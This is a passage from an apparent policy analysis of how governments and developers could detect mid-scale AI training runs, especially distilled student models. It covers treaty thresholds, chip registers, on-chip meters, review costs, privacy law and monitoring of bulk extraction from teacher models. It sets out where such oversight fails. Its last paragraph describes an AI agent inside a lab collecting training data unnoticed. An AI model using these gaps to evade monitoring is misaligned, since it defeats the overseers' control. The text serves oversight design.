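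A developer could measure how likely it is to notice an unauthorised job. A few employees could start training runs of different sizes without telling the security and scheduling teams, then record how many runs anyone questioned and how long they took to do so.

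## Extending oversight to smaller jobs

Researchers and lawmakers have proposed ways to oversee training runs below today's thresholds: lower limits on training compute, pooled billing records, checks on what customers declare, registers of chips, and meters inside the chips. Few of these exist in a form that would reveal a student run. The most far-reaching proposal, a draft treaty, combines nearly all of them.

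### A treaty that starts at 10^22 FLOP

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement for the United States and China to lead. Its authors work at MIRI and want to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until people know how to do it safely. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it. The agreement's limits fall in the middle of the mid-scale range, so it gives a concrete idea of what oversight at that level would involve.

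The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from both the American and Chinese sides before training starts. Its developer hands over the code, the training data and an estimate of the total compute, and American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre check that the developer uses only techniques from an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval.

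A stricter ban, with a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, applies to further training of an existing model, including any model that predates the treaty. Many strong models are already free to download. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can take them back, but think governments can prevent large modifications to them.

The draft also requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a facility that the government has declared. Governments have 120 days to find these clusters and list their locations, chip types, serial numbers and network connections, and must then update the list at least every 90 days. Owners keep their chips, though some may have to move a small cluster into a larger data centre and use it remotely.

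| | Small | Middle | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Not applicable | Needs approval | Needs approval; 4% below the ban |
| Retraining an existing model | No approval needed | Needs approval; 4% below the ban | Banned; nearly 10 times over |
| H100s in the example schedule | 64, in a declared facility | 256, in a declared facility | 1,024, in a declared facility |
| Time on 16 H100s at 40% utilization | 3.5 days | 6 months | Nearly 5 years |

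The treaty would be strictest with developers who retrain existing models, whereas EU law places more duties on those who start from scratch. The treaty's approach makes more sense for student models, because the cheapest capable ones all start from a model that someone else trained.

The small job would still not need approval. On its usual 64 chips, it would run in a declared facility, where inspectors would see a permitted training run. On 16 chips, it would take three and a half days and would not need a declared facility. Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip limit as a compromise. They calculate that a cluster of that size, using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilization, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A lower limit would start to affect hobbyists and would be harder to enforce. They expect governments to find sites with 100,000 chips easily, and probably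 those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and think those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

### Pooled records and checked declarations

No one yet combines different providers' billing records. Ansari points out that a customer refused by one provider can go to another. Seferis and Fist's pooling scheme would close this gap for frontier runs. It flags jobs at about a hundredth of the reporting threshold. If that ratio stayed the same, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would cover the middle job, and lowering it to 10^23 would cover the small one. Providers would need a shared way to identify customers and legal permission to exchange data. They would also have to report within hours to catch the small job while it was running.

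Providers could also compare what customers say a job is for with what the chips do, but none is known to do this routinely. The draft treaty would also let inspectors rerun parts of the declared work. Rerunning 1% of the large job would take about 6,700 chip-hours and cost around $23,000. The same check would cost about $2,300 for the middle job and less than $50 for the small one.

An inspector would need the code, the data and a saved copy of the model from the start of the chosen segment, and would have to allow for small numerical differences between runs. A successful rerun confirms that the declared job took place but does not rule out a second, undeclared job on the same chips, so the inspector also has to account for the rest of the chips' time. This is the only one of these checks that could show that another model wrote the training data, because the inspector sees that data.

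### Registers of chips

The US Congress is considering a more limited form of chip tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes the Chip Security Act as one of three chip-security bills that senators may add to the annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a version that a House committee passed in March. That version would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported chips carry some mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. Commerce could choose on-site audits or "pings", in which a chip answers signals from servers at known locations and the delay is used to calculate its maximum distance from them.

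The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research group at Georgetown University, recommends pings backed by physical inspections. CSET's researchers expect a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and warn of significant shortcomings. They want a single body to know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales.

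A location register would not reveal any of the three example jobs. The large job's 1,024 chips would be in the same approved building whether they were training a student model or answering customers' questions, and the bill does not cover chips that never leave the United States. A register could still help indirectly, because a regulator could use it to choose which small data centres to fit with power meters.

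### Meters inside the chip

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that AI hardware report its computation to its owner and directly to an international agency, which could lower the permitted amount as training methods improved. Ansari describes three ways to meter a chip's computation. One design spreads thousands of tiny circuits across the chip, each deducting from a prepaid allowance of computation. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip to monitor everything that goes in or out. The cheapest option is to adapt the performance counters that H100s already have, but they were made for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware.

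A purpose-built meter would take leading chip companies between 18 months and four years to develop, according to an estimate Ansari cites, and another four years to become widespread. Scher and colleagues think engineers could add monitoring to existing chips in one or two years, provided governments already knew where the chips were.

Even a tamper-proof meter would only count operations. In the small job, each of the 64 chips performs about 3×10^19 FLOP, roughly 3% of what it could do in a month at the same utilization, so the total would look like a day of any other computing work. To recognise a training run, the monitoring body would also need to know which chips had worked together and to have trustworthy versions of the power and activity readings that workload classifiers use.

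### What a lower threshold would cost

No one has published a count of the organisations that each possible threshold would cover, but the figures for known models allow a rough estimate. Epoch AI's data suggest that developers released about 170 models a year above 10^23 FLOP in 2024 and 2025. They also show about ten times as many models above 10^23 as above 10^25, so each tenfold cut in the threshold roughly triples the number of models covered. Scher and colleagues' count of 50 to 100 models above 10^24 by mid-2025 roughly fits this pattern.

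The next table extends the pattern down to 10^21. The upper figures are about four times the lower ones, to allow for models missing from Epoch AI's count. The table assumes each organisation trains three such models a year and a full review takes 100 hours of staff time at $100 an hour, for a total of $10,000. The last column compares this review cost with the price of chip time for a run exactly at the threshold, at $3.39 per chip-hour.

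| Threshold (FLOP) | Runs a year | Organisations | Yearly cost of reviews | Review as a share of the run's chip cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 17 | 6 | $0.2 million | 0.04% |
| 10^24 | 50 | 20 | $0.5 million | 0.4% |
| 10^23 | 170–700 | 60–230 | $2–7 million | 4% |
| 10^22 | 500–2,200 | 180–700 | $5–22 million | 40% |
| 10^21 | 1,700–7,000 | 600–2,300 | $17–70 million | 400% |

These figures are probably too low for late 2026 because the number of large runs has kept growing. The bottom row is the least reliable because it is based on published models, and most fine-tuned models never appear in the databases.

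The total cost would be modest for a government even at 10^22, but the burden on each developer is a bigger problem. A run at 10^23 costs about $240,000, so most organisations above that level are companies or well-funded research projects. At 10^22 the computation costs about $24,000, which a university group could pay from an ordinary grant, and a full review would add 40% to that. At 10^21 the review would cost four times as much as the computation.

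This burden is one of Heim and Koessler's reasons for keeping thresholds high. They were also unsure about separate thresholds for biology, where specialised models need about a hundredth of the compute that general ones do and many more groups can afford to train them. Exempting universities would reduce the burden, but a student model trained in a university lab can be as capable as one trained by a company.

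In a lighter check, the developer would file a short declaration and an official would spend an hour comparing it with the provider's bill. This would cost $100, or about 4% of the cost of a 10^21 FLOP run. The regulator could then save full reviews for larger runs and a random sample of the smaller ones.

### The privacy objection

The more closely a government monitors small jobs, the more customers it watches who have done nothing suspicious. Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring* that some forms of this oversight would violate the US Constitution. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the First Amendment protects people and companies from being forced to speak.

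The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so it does not apply when a cloud provider examines a customer's files for its own reasons. But a provider that searches mainly to help the government can become the government's agent, and the amendment then applies to its searches. Courts have drawn this distinction in cases about child sexual abuse material. Federal law requires online platforms to report such material when they find it but does not require them to look for it, and several appeals courts have held that platforms that choose to look are acting as private parties.

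Lu thinks the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have been safe for the same reason, since it required providers to report training runs they knew about but not to search for them. A law that made providers inspect training data would be harder to defend. No major provider is known to do this already, so the inspections would be hard to justify on business grounds.

If a program flags a job and an official opens the customer's data before any of the provider's employees have looked at the job, the official may learn more than the provider did. Appeals courts disagree about whether the official needs a warrant to open the data in that case.

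Customers must also have a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu argues that many do, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google let them hold their own encryption keys and sell "confidential computing", which hides data from the provider even while the chips are processing it. On this view, encrypting data is like locking it in a container. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, which courts had not protected. Lu replies that the Supreme Court has since treated digital records differently, as in 2014, when it required warrants to search phones. Courts are divided over whether customers give up their privacy by accepting a provider's terms of service.

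Under the First Amendment, a government can usually make companies disclose commercial facts that are uncontroversial and not too burdensome to report. Names, payments and chip-hours meet that test, but a provider's assessment of whether a customer's model could help with cyberattacks may not, because it is a judgement rather than a fact.

Lu's strongest claim is that forcing a provider to write software that breaks its own encryption would be compelled speech. Apple made this argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to unlock an attacker's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way and the court never settled the question. Some scholars think purely functional code is not speech. Lu answers that the code also expresses the providers' public promises about privacy, and that a way into every customer's data would give the government far more access than it needs.

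Supporters of compute oversight can reply that bills and telemetry do not reveal content. Lu largely agrees about bills. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that the phone numbers a person dials are unprotected because the caller has given them to the phone company, which records them for its own business. Lu expects courts to treat compute purchases and usage logs the same way. Chip readings do not reveal content either, but their purpose is to infer what the customer is doing, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that pointing a heat sensor at a house was a search. That ruling depended heavily on the special status of the home, so it offers only limited guidance on data centres.

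The reply has weakened since Lu wrote. In *United States v. Chatrie*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they obtained about two hours of a man's location history from Google, although he had chosen to share it. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) concludes that the ruling casts serious doubt on the older doctrine as applied to digital information. EFF, a digital-rights group that joined a brief in the case, stresses that the Court treated app records held by a technology company as the user's own.

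The Court was concerned with what a person's movements reveal about family, politics and religion. A company's chip-hours reveal little about such things, so reports based on bills would probably survive a legal challenge. The outcome is less certain for detailed readings that a provider collects only because the government orders it to.

The draft treaty conflicts most directly with Lu's argument because it would give officials all of a developer's code and data. It would restrict copying and log who looks at what, but those safeguards do not settle whether the government may look at all. This is a particular problem for student models. A regulator can most safely demand names and chip-hours, but these do not distinguish a student from any other model. The training text could show that a teacher wrote it, but that text has the strongest claim to protection.

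### Why a fixed line goes out of date

Any threshold also becomes less effective as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed falls threefold a year, which is near the low end of current estimates. The largest cluster that governments can safely leave unmonitored would shrink at the same rate, so a limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to train such models. To address this, the draft would restrict research into better training methods, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

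The schedule for on-chip meters has the same weakness. Suppose they take five and a half to eight years to become widespread, and the compute needed for the same result falls threefold each year. A run that needs 10^26 FLOP now would by then need only 2×10^22 to 2×10^23 FLOP, close to the middle job or below it. Training spread over many small sites would further weaken any rule that depends on finding one large cluster.

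A regulator could update the threshold automatically. Heim and Koessler mention keeping it at a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. That would focus attention on the newest models, but the threshold would rise with the frontier, and student jobs would fall further below it every year. Lowering the threshold as training becomes more efficient would keep covering models with the same capabilities, but it would impose the growing burden estimated above.

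### Watching the teacher

The developer of a student model needs the teacher model's outputs before training on them, so controls on the teacher can take effect earlier than any check on the chips used to train the student. The teacher's developer can protect the weights from theft and watch for customers who extract answers in bulk.

Anthropic's 2026 account of the campaigns against Claude suggests that a model provider can detect activity at a smaller scale than checks on chips can. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI together took about 3 million of the 16 million exchanges, roughly a fifth of the text that the small job would need. Anthropic therefore detected at least two campaigns that would not have crossed any reporting threshold or shown up on a power meter, though it cannot know how many others it missed. The exchanges averaged fewer than 700 per account, which is normal for a busy user, so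 detection depended on linking the accounts.

Larger jobs would be harder to hide from the provider of a commercial teacher model. If each exchange were the same length, the middle job would need about 3.2 billion exchanges (200 times as many as Anthropic counted) and the large job 8 billion (500 times as many).

This kind of monitoring is also easier to defend legally in the United States. A developer that looks for bulk extraction is protecting its product and enforcing its terms, and Lu notes that courts have accepted similar business reasons from Facebook and Microsoft. If the developer also told cloud providers which companies it suspected, a provider could check whether any of them had recently rented a cluster. A match would give the provider a reason to look at one training job among thousands, something that bills and chip readings rarely do.

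None of this helps if the teacher model's weights are public or have been stolen. A developer can download DeepSeek-R1 or a Qwen3 model and generate as much text as it wants on rented chips, without sending any requests to the company that made the model.

An AI agent inside the company that built the teacher model may already have permission to query it, and heavy internal use is normal there. To notice that such an agent was collecting training data, the company would have to log requests from its own staff and agents as carefully as those from customers, and compare the internal requests with the projects it had approved.
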